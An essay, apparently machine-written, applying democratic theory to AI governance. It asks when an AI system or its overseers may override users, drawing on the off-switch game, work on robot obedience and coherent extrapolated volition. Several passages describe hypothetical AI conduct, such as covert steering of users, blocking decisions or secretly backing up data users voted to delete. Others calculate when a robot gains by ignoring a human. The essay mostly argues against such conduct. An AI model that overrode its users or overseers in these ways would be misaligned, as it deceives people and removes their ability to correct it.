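Ely built his theory on the concerns about political processes and minorities. He compared a judge to a referee, who should step in when a team breaks the rules but not because the wrong team has scored. In Tennessee, for example, the legislature had not redrawn its districts since 1901, while people moved to the cities. By the early 1960s, as one Supreme Court justice calculated, a vote in rural Moore County was worth 19 in Hamilton County. Voters couldn't expect the legislators to fix this, because the legislators owed their seats to the old map.

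By contrast, Ely had criticised the Court's 1973 decision establishing a constitutional right to abortion. He would have voted for a similar law as a legislator, but he thought the judges had imposed a value they could not find in the Constitution.

Limits on campaign spending are a hard case for his theory. Suppose a city's voters approve a cap of $50,000 per candidate. Supporters say the cap opens up the political process, because rich donors no longer decide who gets heard. Opponents say it closes the process, because challengers must spend heavily to become as well known as the mayor. Both arguments are about process, but a judge can't choose between them without deciding whether political equality means an equal freedom to spend or a roughly equal chance to be heard. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe made this objection more generally in 1980, arguing that theories about process depend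 on values they claim to avoid.

The judge could apply a narrower test by asking whether voters would be able to repeal the cap if they came to dislike it. If challengers still win about as often as before, she should leave it alone. But suppose the council sets a $2,000 cap for its own elections while using public money to send its newsletter to every home. The cap then keeps the people most likely to repeal it from being heard, which gives her a reason to strike it down that doesn't depend on a full theory of equality.

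This test would miss some serious injustices. A law against a minority's religious dress, for instance, might not affect elections. Under Ely's theory, a judge could still strike it down if it came from prejudice, but the judge would have to distinguish prejudice from sincere moral disapproval, which is again a question of values.

Waldron has a more basic objection to judicial review. People disagree about democratic procedures just as they disagree about justice, and judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote, so moving the question to a court only means that fewer people vote on it. One reply is that legislators shouldn't judge the rules that keep them in office. But judges who review legislation are also ruling on the extent of their own power. Since Waldron assumes reasonably healthy democratic institutions, his argument applies much more to the $50,000 cap than to an attempt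 to cancel elections.

### Kirshner's limits

The political scientist Alexander Kirshner defends a more restrained version of militant democracy in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). According to Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013), he argues that a democracy may exclude a group whose participation threatens other people's rights or jeopardises representative government.

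Kirshner starts from the claim that anti-democrats have the same interest in taking part as everyone else. Someone who wants to abolish elections may also have a pension, a sick child and views on the local bus service, and officials have less reason to care about these if that person can't vote. Holding anti-democratic views is therefore not enough to justify excluding someone. Intervention should only stop people from violating others' democratic rights, not try to build an ideal democracy.

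Kirshner also thinks that those who intervene are responsible for the harm they cause. They have restricted people with a real claim to take part, so besides winning the immediate fight, they should limit the damage and aim to bring those people back into ordinary politics.

Kirshner's main example, in a 2019 chapter called *Militant Democracy Defended*, is the US Voting Rights Act of 1965. For decades, officials in some states had kept Black citizens from voting, and whenever a court blocked one method, they invented another. The Act required places with a record of this to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court before changing their election rules. The requirement was a response to what officials had done, regardless of what they believed. Those officials could still vote, campaign and run for office, and their states could contest the decisions. Kirshner argues that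 the requirement, which the Supreme Court effectively ended in 2013, had made the country more democratic.

Some critics say any such restriction treats the people it restricts as lesser citizens. Kirshner answers with the example of a woman who sincerely believes she is twice as wise as her neighbours and tries to vote twice. The poll workers don't insult her by refusing the second ballot. Similarly, stopping a majority from cancelling the next election takes away a power its members never had a fair claim to.

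Under this approach, the response may come too late. Loewenstein warned that a party can prepare its takeover while obeying the law. Schupmann adds that some parties keep elections but dismantle other liberal rights, so they may not count as a threat under a theory that covers only attacks on political participation. Whether they do depends partly on how broadly participation is defined. Unfair districts and limits on speech clearly affect it, but a constitutional privilege for Christianity may not.

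### Should Germany ban the AfD?

The dispute over whether to ban the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) is a good test of these ideas. The AfD won 12.6 per cent of the vote in Germany's 2017 election and about a fifth, over ten million votes, in 2025. That year, the domestic intelligence agency labelled the party extremist in a 1,100-page report, and the party challenged the label in court. The Social Democrats and Greens proposed asking the Constitutional Court for a ban, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz was sceptical. In January 2026 it was still unclear whether anyone would apply for one.

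The main worry about party bans is that governments will use them against rivals. Stone, in *Democratic Equality and Militant Democracy*, thinks democracies should therefore use them sparingly or not at all, and generally prefers measures that apply to every party. Germany guards against abuse by having an independent court, not the government, make the decision, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings for the prohibition of a political party*. The court can ban a party only if the party takes an aggressive stance against the democratic system and wants to abolish it; spreading anti-constitutional ideas is not enough. However, only the federal government and the two legislative chambers can apply for a ban, so the AfD's rivals decide whether a case begins.

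An article on Oxford University Press's blog that defends disqualification argues that democracies should act early, as West Germany did when it banned two small parties in 1952 and 1956. It also argues that banning a popular party can be acceptable, even if this means acting against a majority. But acting early has become harder. In 2017, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to ban the neo-Nazi NPD because the party had no realistic prospect of achieving its unconstitutional aims. A party may therefore be too weak to ban until it has become so popular that banning it would do great harm.

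The legal scholar Bojan Bugarič opposes party bans in Verfassungsblog's *Defending Democracy Against Itself* (2026). He argues that bans confirm what populists tell their voters about a distant elite, and that other parties should address the grievances behind the AfD's support. He also describes a petition to ban two left-wing parties in Slovenia, one of them an ordinary social democratic party. The country's Constitutional Court rejected the petition as unfounded. The case is some evidence that people will try to misuse bans and that a court can stop them.

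Under Kirshner's limits, the intelligence report's content matters more than its length. A harsh immigration policy wouldn't justify a ban, but serious plans to deprive some citizens of their votes might. A ban would remove the party's members from the federal parliament, so its voters would lose representation on pensions and hospitals as well as immigration. The court should therefore consider milder measures first. In 2024, for example, it cut off state funding for the NPD's successor for six years, which left supporters free to vote for the party.

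### The charge of elitism

Malkopoulou and Norman object to the attitude behind militant democracy. Loewenstein wrote in a second article that liberal democracy suits "only the political aristocrats among the nations", and he wanted to protect the state from emotional masses. His modern successors are more respectful, but Malkopoulou and Norman think they still give judges and party leaders the main role and citizens a passive one. They add that officials who can ban parties dominate people even if they never use that power, because everyone's political freedom then depends on how officials define an enemy.

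They prefer what they call the social model of self-defence, which aims to make people less receptive to extremism by reducing insecurity and inequality. Critics have called this elitist too, because it treats some people's politics as a symptom of their circumstances. The philosopher Kjartan Koch Mikalsen replies in *Democratic Self-Defense*, on the Blog of the APA, that anyone can be swayed by non-rational means, and that admitting this doesn't deny anyone's ability to reason. His reply is only convincing if officials accept that they can be swayed too, since judges also have fears and loyalties.

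The social model also can't replace emergency powers. Better schools and pensions might prevent a crisis in twenty years, but they won't help if a party with two-thirds of the seats plans to abolish elections next month. The objection about domination applies to many powers that democracies need, including the power to prosecute. Kirshner's answer is to constrain officials with hearings, courts and appeals. He also points out that inaction can be arbitrary, as when the US Supreme Court, for much of its history, declined to judge whether political systems were truly republican while states kept Black citizens from voting.

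### Binding later majorities

Even a well-designed entrenched rule limits people who never agreed to it. In the 1789 *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. Using French mortality figures, he calculated that half the people over 21 in a stable society would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". By this rule, the Basic Law would have lapsed in 1968.

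Jefferson didn't think the power to repeal old laws was enough, because factions and bribery can block a repeal that most people want. A law with an end date expires unless somebody renews it.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied that constant revision would encourage factions, and that a country might be left without a government if people failed to agree in time. He also argued that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit. His deepest objection was that a majority binds a minority only because everyone has supposedly accepted majority rule, and people born later have never expressly done so. Unless their silence counts as agreement, each of them would have to consent before any vote could bind them.

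Tacit agreement is a reasonable basis for laws that people could change if they objected. It is a much weaker basis for an unamendable clause, because silence is weak evidence of agreement when objecting can't change anything.

Condorcet proposed a middle way in his 1793 draft constitution for France, which required a national convention to review it in the twentieth year after its adoption. The constitution would stay in force in the meantime, avoiding Madison's gap between governments, and people could reopen the question without organising a revolt. The French assembly adopted a different constitution.

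Jefferson's principle doesn't support a majority that wants to end voting, because that majority would be binding everyone who came after it. Entrenching elections only stops later majorities from abolishing them, whereas letting one majority abolish elections could take every option from all its successors. But this argument justifies entrenching only a few rules, and a court can extend the list by interpreting it broadly. Periodic review is therefore useful even for rules that protect the power to choose.

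### Which parts apply to AI systems?

The users of an AI system are not a people, and most of them can leave. The vote to remove the panel in the invented case isn't an attack on democracy. If users miss the panel, they can ask for it back next year, as long as someone still consults them then.

Some decisions about AI systems do resemble constitutional ones, because later users would have little or no way to reverse them.

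| What users might vote for | Could later users reverse it? | How far the constitutional argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the panel | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Removing the reset button | Yes, but the assistant keeps building on its old profiles until then | Partly |
| Ending data export | Yes, but anyone who leaves before then must start again | Strongly, because leaving is users' main protection |
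| Deleting everyone's saved history | No | Strongly, though each user may delete her own |
| Publishing the model's weights | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Strongly, if the model might prove dangerous |
| Abolishing binding votes on the rules | Only if the company agrees | Strongly |

One of GPT-4o's supporters made the proposal about weights. It shows that wanting to keep choices open can be a reason against both destroying a model's weights, which rules out using it again, and publishing them, which rules out withdrawing it. An overseer that cares about reversibility would keep a secure copy and do neither until it knew more.

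Jefferson's calculation gives a much shorter period for a service than for a country. If a fifth of users leave each year, half of those who voted for a rule will be gone in just over three years. An entrenched rule should come up for review at least that often, and new users should be able to vote on it.

Ely's argument applies more readily to companies than to their users. A company resembles the Tennessee legislators, who controlled the rules that kept them in power. Facebook itself closed the channel for change when it abolished its users' votes. A company that relies on militant democracy to overrule its users also lacks the independent court that makes a German party ban easier to defend.

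Kirshner's limits would support overruling users in one case. Suppose the invented company had promised to follow its users' votes, and 70 per cent of users vote for a single proposal to remove the panel and never hold another vote. The company should remove the panel but keep holding votes, and the people who wanted to end the votes should still be able to take part in all of them. The majority would get the product it asked for, and voting would be optional. The other 30 per cent, and everyone who signs up later, would still have a say.

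## Should the AI system itself ever act against its users, or only its overseers?

Suppose the invented company gives in and removes the panel. The assistant itself could still act on the engineers' worry by warning users about what they are losing, declining to help delete the panel's code, or quietly steering people towards asking for the panel back. Whether it should do any of these depends on how its judgement compares with its users', and on what happens if it gets that comparison wrong. Researchers have studied both questions with simple mathematical models.

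### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot, which can stand for any AI system, that is considering an action. The robot wants whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure what the action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

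If she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good. But people make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, switching off is worth 0, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Then

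acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Waiting is worth 6 if she never errs and 5 if she errs one time in ten. If her error rate *e* exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring her.

More generally, if the robot assigns probability *p* to the action being good and the stakes stay the same, waiting beats acting as long as *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good will therefore stop deferring to anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. Larger possible harms favour waiting, so if a bad action would cause a loss of 100 instead of 10, the same robot should defer until the human's error rate reaches about 34 per cent.

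This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct. But a system with too little confidence is ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem by making it doubt everything. In the researchers' simulations, adding more doubt than the evidence justified made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

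Some people clearly shouldn't be able to switch an AI system off, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. But the car's makers can decide that in advance for all toddlers, and other people can check their reasons. When an assistant decides during a conversation that a particular adult reasons like a toddler, nobody checks that judgment.

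The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch first, find out more, and then decide for itself. The original analysis also assumed that people's errors follow a simple pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics, but someone still has to supply the beliefs about human error that those statistics are based on.

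A majority can play the human's role in the game. If the 101 independent voters described earlier are each slightly better than chance, their majority errs about 16 per cent of the time and waiting is worth 4.4. If a shared distortion makes each voter slightly worse than chance, the majority errs 84 per cent of the time and waiting is worth −2.4. The robot's reason to overrule the majority therefore depends heavily on which kind of group it thinks it faces.

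### What always obeying would cost

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from the same person. The robot can see the features of each option, such as a hotel's price and noise level, but not how much she cares about each feature. It can either follow every order or estimate her priorities from all her orders so far and choose the option that is best according to that estimate.

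They proved that if a person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that makes the best use of her orders will on average serve her better than one that always obeys. This is because many orders reveal more about what she wants than one does. If a traveller has picked quiet hotels twenty times and today picks one above a nightclub, the latest choice is probably a mistake.

In their simulations, which had ten options and ten features, the robot estimated the person's priorities with a simple method, picking those that made her past orders most likely. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. Its eventual gain was larger with people who chose badly, but took longer because bad choices reveal less about what someone wants.

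These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person, so Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when it doesn't. The robot using the simple method behaved the same even if it was wrong about how often she erred, because the mistake made all her priorities look proportionally stronger or weaker without changing their order. But the robot that was best in theory weighed her orders against its prior beliefs about people, so if it overestimated how often she erred, it gave her orders too little weight.

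In the simulations, leaving out something the user cared about did more damage than including something irrelevant. Suppose an assistant books trips on the assumption that people want them cheap and fast. One user keeps ordering a slow, expensive train because she is afraid of flying. The assistant can't represent her fear, so it treats her orders as mistakes and books a flight. Robots that were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because it made the robots more obedient and they still did better than the one that always obeyed.

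Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first ten orders regardless of its own assessment, and test whether its model can explain each one. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen long-run results when it wasn't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

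Both models assume that the system can't change the human's preferences and that her errors come only from her own noise. An assistant that has flattered its users for two years has helped cause their errors, so it can't attribute their error rate to them alone.

### The estimate of human error

In these models, the claim that distortion has made users' choices unreliable means that *e* is high. A system has trouble measuring *e* because it has to compare people's choices with the correct ones, and it may have only its own judgement of which choices are correct.

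Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals and believes that 95 are good, with each equally likely to be one of them. Its user rejects 20. If the assistant is right, at most five of those rejections are correct, so she has made at least 15 mistakes in 100 decisions. That is well above the 5 per cent error rate at which a robot this confident stops deferring. But if only 80 of the proposals were good, she may have rejected exactly the 20 bad ones and made no mistakes. An assistant with worse judgement will therefore see its user as less reliable.

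In the original example, wrongly ignoring a person also loses more than wrongly deferring to one. A robot that ignores a perfect human gets 2 instead of 6, a loss of 4. A robot that defers to someone no better than a coin flip gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. Deferring becomes a serious mistake only when people are worse than chance, as they might be if they all shared a distortion, so a system should need unusually strong evidence before concluding that they are.

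A perverse incentive makes this worse. According to the off-switch game, an assistant whose flattery made its users less reliable would have more reason to stop deferring to them, so the harm it had done could justify giving it more power over them.

Overseers such as the company's engineers also judge users' errors by their own standards, and may be wrong. But other people can question the engineers, examine their data and replace them. The engineers also don't take part in every user's conversations, whereas one model may talk to millions of people and repeat the same mistake with each of them.

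Sometimes a system does have good evidence that someone has made a mistake. If a user tells her assistant to pay a $5,000 invoice that she paid last week, the assistant can show her the receipt, which is usually enough. A few people will ignore even good evidence, but the assistant can then show the same evidence to an overseer. An assistant that can't show its evidence to anyone hasn't earned people's trust in its judgment.

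### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the most ambitious case for having an AI system follow what people would want if they knew better, instead of what they want now, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request and disappoint him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his *volition*, which here is box B.

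Hatred, as well as ignorance, can make Fred's decisions differ from his volition. Suppose he decides to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, but says he is protecting others. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the killing once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky wouldn't count it as part of his volition.

Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. His best argument is that people's moral views improve. He points out that segregated buses are within living memory. A system that followed the white majority then would have kept Black passengers at the back, and today's majorities may hold views that will look just as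 bad. He also didn't want programmers to fix a list of moral principles, because they might get the list wrong and leave everyone stuck with it.

He didn't want a simple vote among the extrapolated selves either. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant descendants were likely to value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he suggested, that might justify a ban on destroying cheesecakes, but not filling our lives with them. Where humanity has not made up its mind, the AI should leave options open. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Later in the essay, though, he worried that building in these rules about agreement from the start could make the programmers'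 first attempt too hard to replace.

The proposal partly supports the engineers at the invented company, since they aim to keep options open. But its critics have at least three serious objections.

One problem is that nobody can verify an extrapolation of what someone wants. Yudkowsky notes that people have no display on the back of the neck showing their volition. Someone has to define a procedure for working it out, and calling its output a person's volition doesn't make it accurate. Yudkowsky jokes that one could picture Fred as a potted plant and read his wishes from the waving leaves. He also distinguishes extrapolations by their *distance*. Fred will accept a short one as soon as someone explains it, and he can confirm it by opening box B. A long one may be incomprehensible to him. If users still object after hearing the explanation, an overseer is left with a long extrapolation, which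 nobody can check.

Another objection is that people may never agree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. More knowledge might not lead them to agree, and what they ended up wanting could depend on which arguments they heard first. An AI that acts only on agreement might then be unable to act in most real disputes. *Position* argues that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It would hold AI systems to a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, and let them adapt to people's values only above that minimum, though somebody would still have to choose it.

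The objection about power seems to me the most important for present systems.

Whoever builds the AI chooses how to extrapolate people's wishes. Yudkowsky conceded that this initial choice would have a large effect, although he thought programmers deserved no more of a vote than anyone else. A company that claimed to speak for its users' wiser selves could overrule the actual users on every question. Yudkowsky wouldn't let people overrule each other this way. He wrote that if Fred, a hypothetical person, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But he thought a vastly powerful AI needed different precautions, because warning Fred and then granting a wish that kills him would be little better than murder.

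Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the proposal to an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. The invented company doesn't qualify, because it can't stop its assistant from flattering people. The assistant can still make short extrapolations and check them, by telling Fred about box B and asking him again.

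### What developers tell their models

Developers have to give today's models more practical instructions. Anthropic does this with a constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls a crucial part of training, and OpenAI does it with its Model Spec. Both companies leave most choices to users, but neither asks its models for complete obedience.

Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. Removing a safeguard for everyone is not within any one user's purview, so this rule doesn't settle the dispute about the panel. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI put more emphasis on intellectual freedom and promised that people could explore and debate ideas with AI "without arbitrary restrictions",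 subject to guardrails against real harm.

The companies' rules on manipulation are similar. Askell and colleagues describe flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. The Model Spec of February 2025 told models not to steer users to pursue the models' own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. Under either company's rules, the assistant shouldn't secretly campaign for the panel.

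Both also address reliance. Claude, for example, may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of it. In October 2025 OpenAI added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Such rules are hard to apply because a model usually has access only to the conversation, so it may be unable to tell whether someone who talks to it every night has no friends or is awake with a newborn.

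Under Anthropic's rules, Claude may decline a request it thinks is wrong as a "conscientious objector", whether the request comes from a user or from Anthropic itself. Askell and colleagues also warn that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. OpenAI relies more on its ranking of instructions, which puts the company's own rules at the top.

The documents are most restrictive about an AI system acting alone. Anthropic currently ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's broader ethical principles, and wants this to hold even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. If an instruction to stop really comes from Anthropic, Claude should stop, though it may say that it disagrees. Anthropic explains that stopping rarely does harm and that being able to stop a faulty model is an important safeguard. By late 2025, the Model Spec also barred OpenAI's models from adopting goals such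 as avoiding shutdown or enforcing laws and morality on their own initiative.

In terms of the off-switch game, Anthropic's rule makes the model's deference independent of its own estimate of *e*, which is sensible if that estimate is unreliable. The rule also fits Anthropic's account of when to prefer firm rules to judgement. Askell and colleagues generally favour judgement, but think rules make more sense when errors are very harmful, when a model's judgement may not be robust, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. All three conditions are likely to hold when a system is deciding whether to overrule a majority.

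Critics can fairly object that companies wrote these rules and put themselves near the top. A model that never resists its developer can't stop the developer from abusing its position. But a model that resisted whenever it thought users' later choices were at risk would be very hard to correct if it had misunderstood what those choices required. An entrenched constitutional rule is similarly hard to correct. Open refusal is a reasonable compromise, because a model can refuse to help its developer deceive users without taking control of anything.

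### Warning and refusing openly

A warning is the easiest act to defend. Before the vote on the panel and reset button, the assistant could tell users that removing both would leave them unable to clear its profile of them. Users lose only a few seconds, and they can decide that the warning is wrong. The assistant should include the case for removal, though, and give the warning only once, because repeating it in every conversation with millions of users would be campaigning.

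Refusal takes more from users, but they know about it and can look for help elsewhere. Other people can also count refusals and notice when a model refuses wrongly. Suppose the company asks the assistant to write a notice falsely saying that the reset button never worked. The assistant should decline and explain why. The company can still write the notice itself, but it can't use the assistant to mislead people.

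Because many people may use the same model, its refusal can do more harm than a human objector's. A patient refused by one pharmacist can usually go to another, but a model that answers most people's questions biases the vote if it won't help anyone argue for removing the panel. So a model should refuse only the specific act it objects to, and should help people on both sides of a legitimate dispute. An agent should also raise any objection before it starts a task, because stopping halfway through moving a company's files, for example, could do more damage than finishing.

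### Steering people covertly

The best argument for covert steering is that warning people openly sometimes fails. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner warning people about a sycophantic chatbot did not reliably reduce its influence. If the assistant could restore people's interest in opposing views by adding selected facts without telling them, it might do more good than any notice.

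*Position* explains why this is dangerous. If developers train a system only on how well things turn out for people, it will learn that lies can improve outcomes. Exaggerating how well a treatment works makes patients more likely to follow it, and leaving out the strengths of a doomed business plan may protect someone's savings. Unlike sycophancy, this deception is rewarded for producing good outcomes rather than for winning approval. The paper therefore treats honesty as a limit that no benefit can override, and a system that can't help honestly can always refuse.

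Covert steering also removes the check that made deference valuable. In the off-switch game, waiting works because the robot tells the human what it plans to do. A system that secretly steers her acts without asking and changes the judgement she might later have used to correct it. If users then ask for the panel back, nobody can tell whether the assistant was right about what they wanted or persuaded them to want it.

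The line is not always sharp, since every answer puts something first. *Position* allows a system to choose its framing, emphasis and order of information, as an honest doctor may mention the chance of recovery before the side effects because the patient is frightened. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person asked "Why did you tell me that first?" and got an honest answer. The doctor's influence would pass this test. If the assistant's honest answer would be "to make you vote for the panel", it shouldn't try to influence the person that way.

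### Taking the decision away

A system can also seize a decision, for example by blocking the code change or locking users out of a setting. It might do this openly, which is better than secret steering in one way, but people may be unable to reverse it.

The case for letting an AI system itself act against its users is strongest in emergencies, when waiting for a person would take too long. A car that brakes for a pedestrian while its driver is looking at her phone isn't overruling a choice she has thought through. Automatic braking also does only one thing, drivers and regulators know about it in advance, and people can test how often it brakes by mistake. An overseer could give an assistant a similar power to hold a suspicious bank transfer for an hour. The assistant would then be applying a rule that people had made and could change, and a person could review what it did.

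A system that invents such a power for itself offers none of this protection, even if it means well. Suppose 70 per cent of users vote to delete everyone's saved history, and the company tells an AI agent to carry this out. The agent would be right to point out that nobody can undo the deletion and to ask for confirmation, because waiting a day does little harm. It could also refuse. But if it secretly makes a backup to keep people's options open, it will have kept private records that many of them voted to destroy. It will have protected one later choice by taking away another, and nobody will know to object. An overseer should therefore restrict what an agent can do, and not depend on it to recognise the limits of its authority.

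The invented assistant may therefore warn users, help both sides make their case and decline to deceive anyone. If it has evidence that its flattery changed the result of the vote, it should give that evidence to the company and, if the company allows, to the users. An overseer whom other people can question and replace should decide whether to keep the panel against the users' wishes.

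## What must a developer or oversight body do for an override to be legitimate?

An overseer that people can question and replace still has to decide whether to act as its users' *delegate*, carrying out their instructions, or as their *trustee*, using its own judgement on their behalf. People have argued about this choice since the eighteenth century, mostly in relation to members of parliament.

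### Delegates and trustees

The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774, just after the city elected him to the British Parliament. Bristol's other new member had told the voters that his will should be subservient to theirs. Burke replied that a representative should give voters' wishes great weight and always put their interests before his own, but that he also owes them his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

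Burke's best argument was that voters who issue binding instructions decide before Parliament has debated the matter, and may be hundreds of miles from the people who hear the arguments. The hypothetical company could similarly argue that its users haven't seen its test results. But news travelled slowly in 1774, while the company could send its evidence to every user this afternoon, and a trustee who knows more than the people she serves should usually start by telling them what she knows.

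Burke also risked being voted out for acting against his constituents' wishes, whereas the company's users have no vote on who runs it. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he caused so much discontent that he had no chance of winning there in 1780. He withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The editor thinks Burke may well have been right on the issues, but he lost Bristol's support anyway.

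In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that someone who only follows orders, or who ignores people's wishes, doesn't represent them. On her account, a representative may go against people's wishes, but should do so rarely and must be able to explain each conflict in terms of their interests. This standard suits an overseer better than Burke's speech does, because outsiders can count how often the overseer overrules users. A company that overrules its users every month doesn't represent them, even if each decision seems justified on its own.

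### What a fiduciary duty adds

A *fiduciary* is someone legally required to act loyally for another person, as a lawyer must for a client. Burke's trustee answers to his conscience and, every few years, to the voters. A fiduciary must also avoid conflicts of interest, or at least disclose them and get consent, and the person she serves can sue her. A financial adviser who secretly accepts a commission breaks this duty even if the investment does well.

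Company directors owe fiduciary duties, but not to users. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in an ordinary US corporation only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware law allows to pursue other aims too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to prepare for selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

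Users have little power to enforce that duty. Anthropic concedes that becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't make directors directly accountable to people other than stockholders. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If the company neglected its users, those without such a stake would have to rely on a large investor to sue.

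The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors can't be loyal to both users and stockholders if the business depends on keeping people's attention. The objection applies to the invented company, which earns more when users stay longer. But it is a better argument against a vague duty of loyalty than against a few firm rules, such as a ban on deceiving users or secretly profiting from advice to them.

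A duty to users alone would also leave out people harmed by false rumours. A duty to everyone affected would be too broad, because a board could defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gains from it. Users should probably have a few rights that they can enforce themselves, and a body that doesn't profit from the result should weigh the interests of everyone affected.

### Four overseers in late 2026

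Several kinds of body now oversee decisions about AI systems or online platforms.

| Body | Main power | Who chooses its members | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on individual cases, and advice on policy | At first Meta and the co-chairs it picked, now mainly the Board | Nobody elected; a trust that Meta funds pays for it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most directors | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Its stated purpose, which some stockholders can enforce |
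| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Overseeing safety decisions, and halting releases | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | That board, which is bound by the Foundation's mission |
| Regulators under the EU AI Act | Fines, and orders to withdraw a system | National governments and the European Commission | Courts and elected governments |

None of them answers directly to a product's users. The regulators are the only ones that the companies neither created nor staffed.

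The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but the board's policy recommendations do not, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations to which Meta has responded, though responding doesn't necessarily mean complying. Of the 89 recommendations that Meta sorts by status in an appendix to that report, 21 are complete, 49 are in progress, 17 are long-term and 2 will get no further updates.

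Anthropic's Trust has more power over its company but uses it less directly. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic says they choose their own successors after consulting the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can replace most directors but can't itself dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, so a body like this would probably never consider a panel of opposing views.

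The Trust can lose its majority on the board when one of its directors leaves. When Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. One of those directors resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive breaking ties.

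A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, through what Anthropic describes as a "failsafe". An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised concerns about this provision and noted that the company and some groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. Under the structure planned for the share sale, Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Neither a subscription nor ordinary shares would give users control over the rules, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

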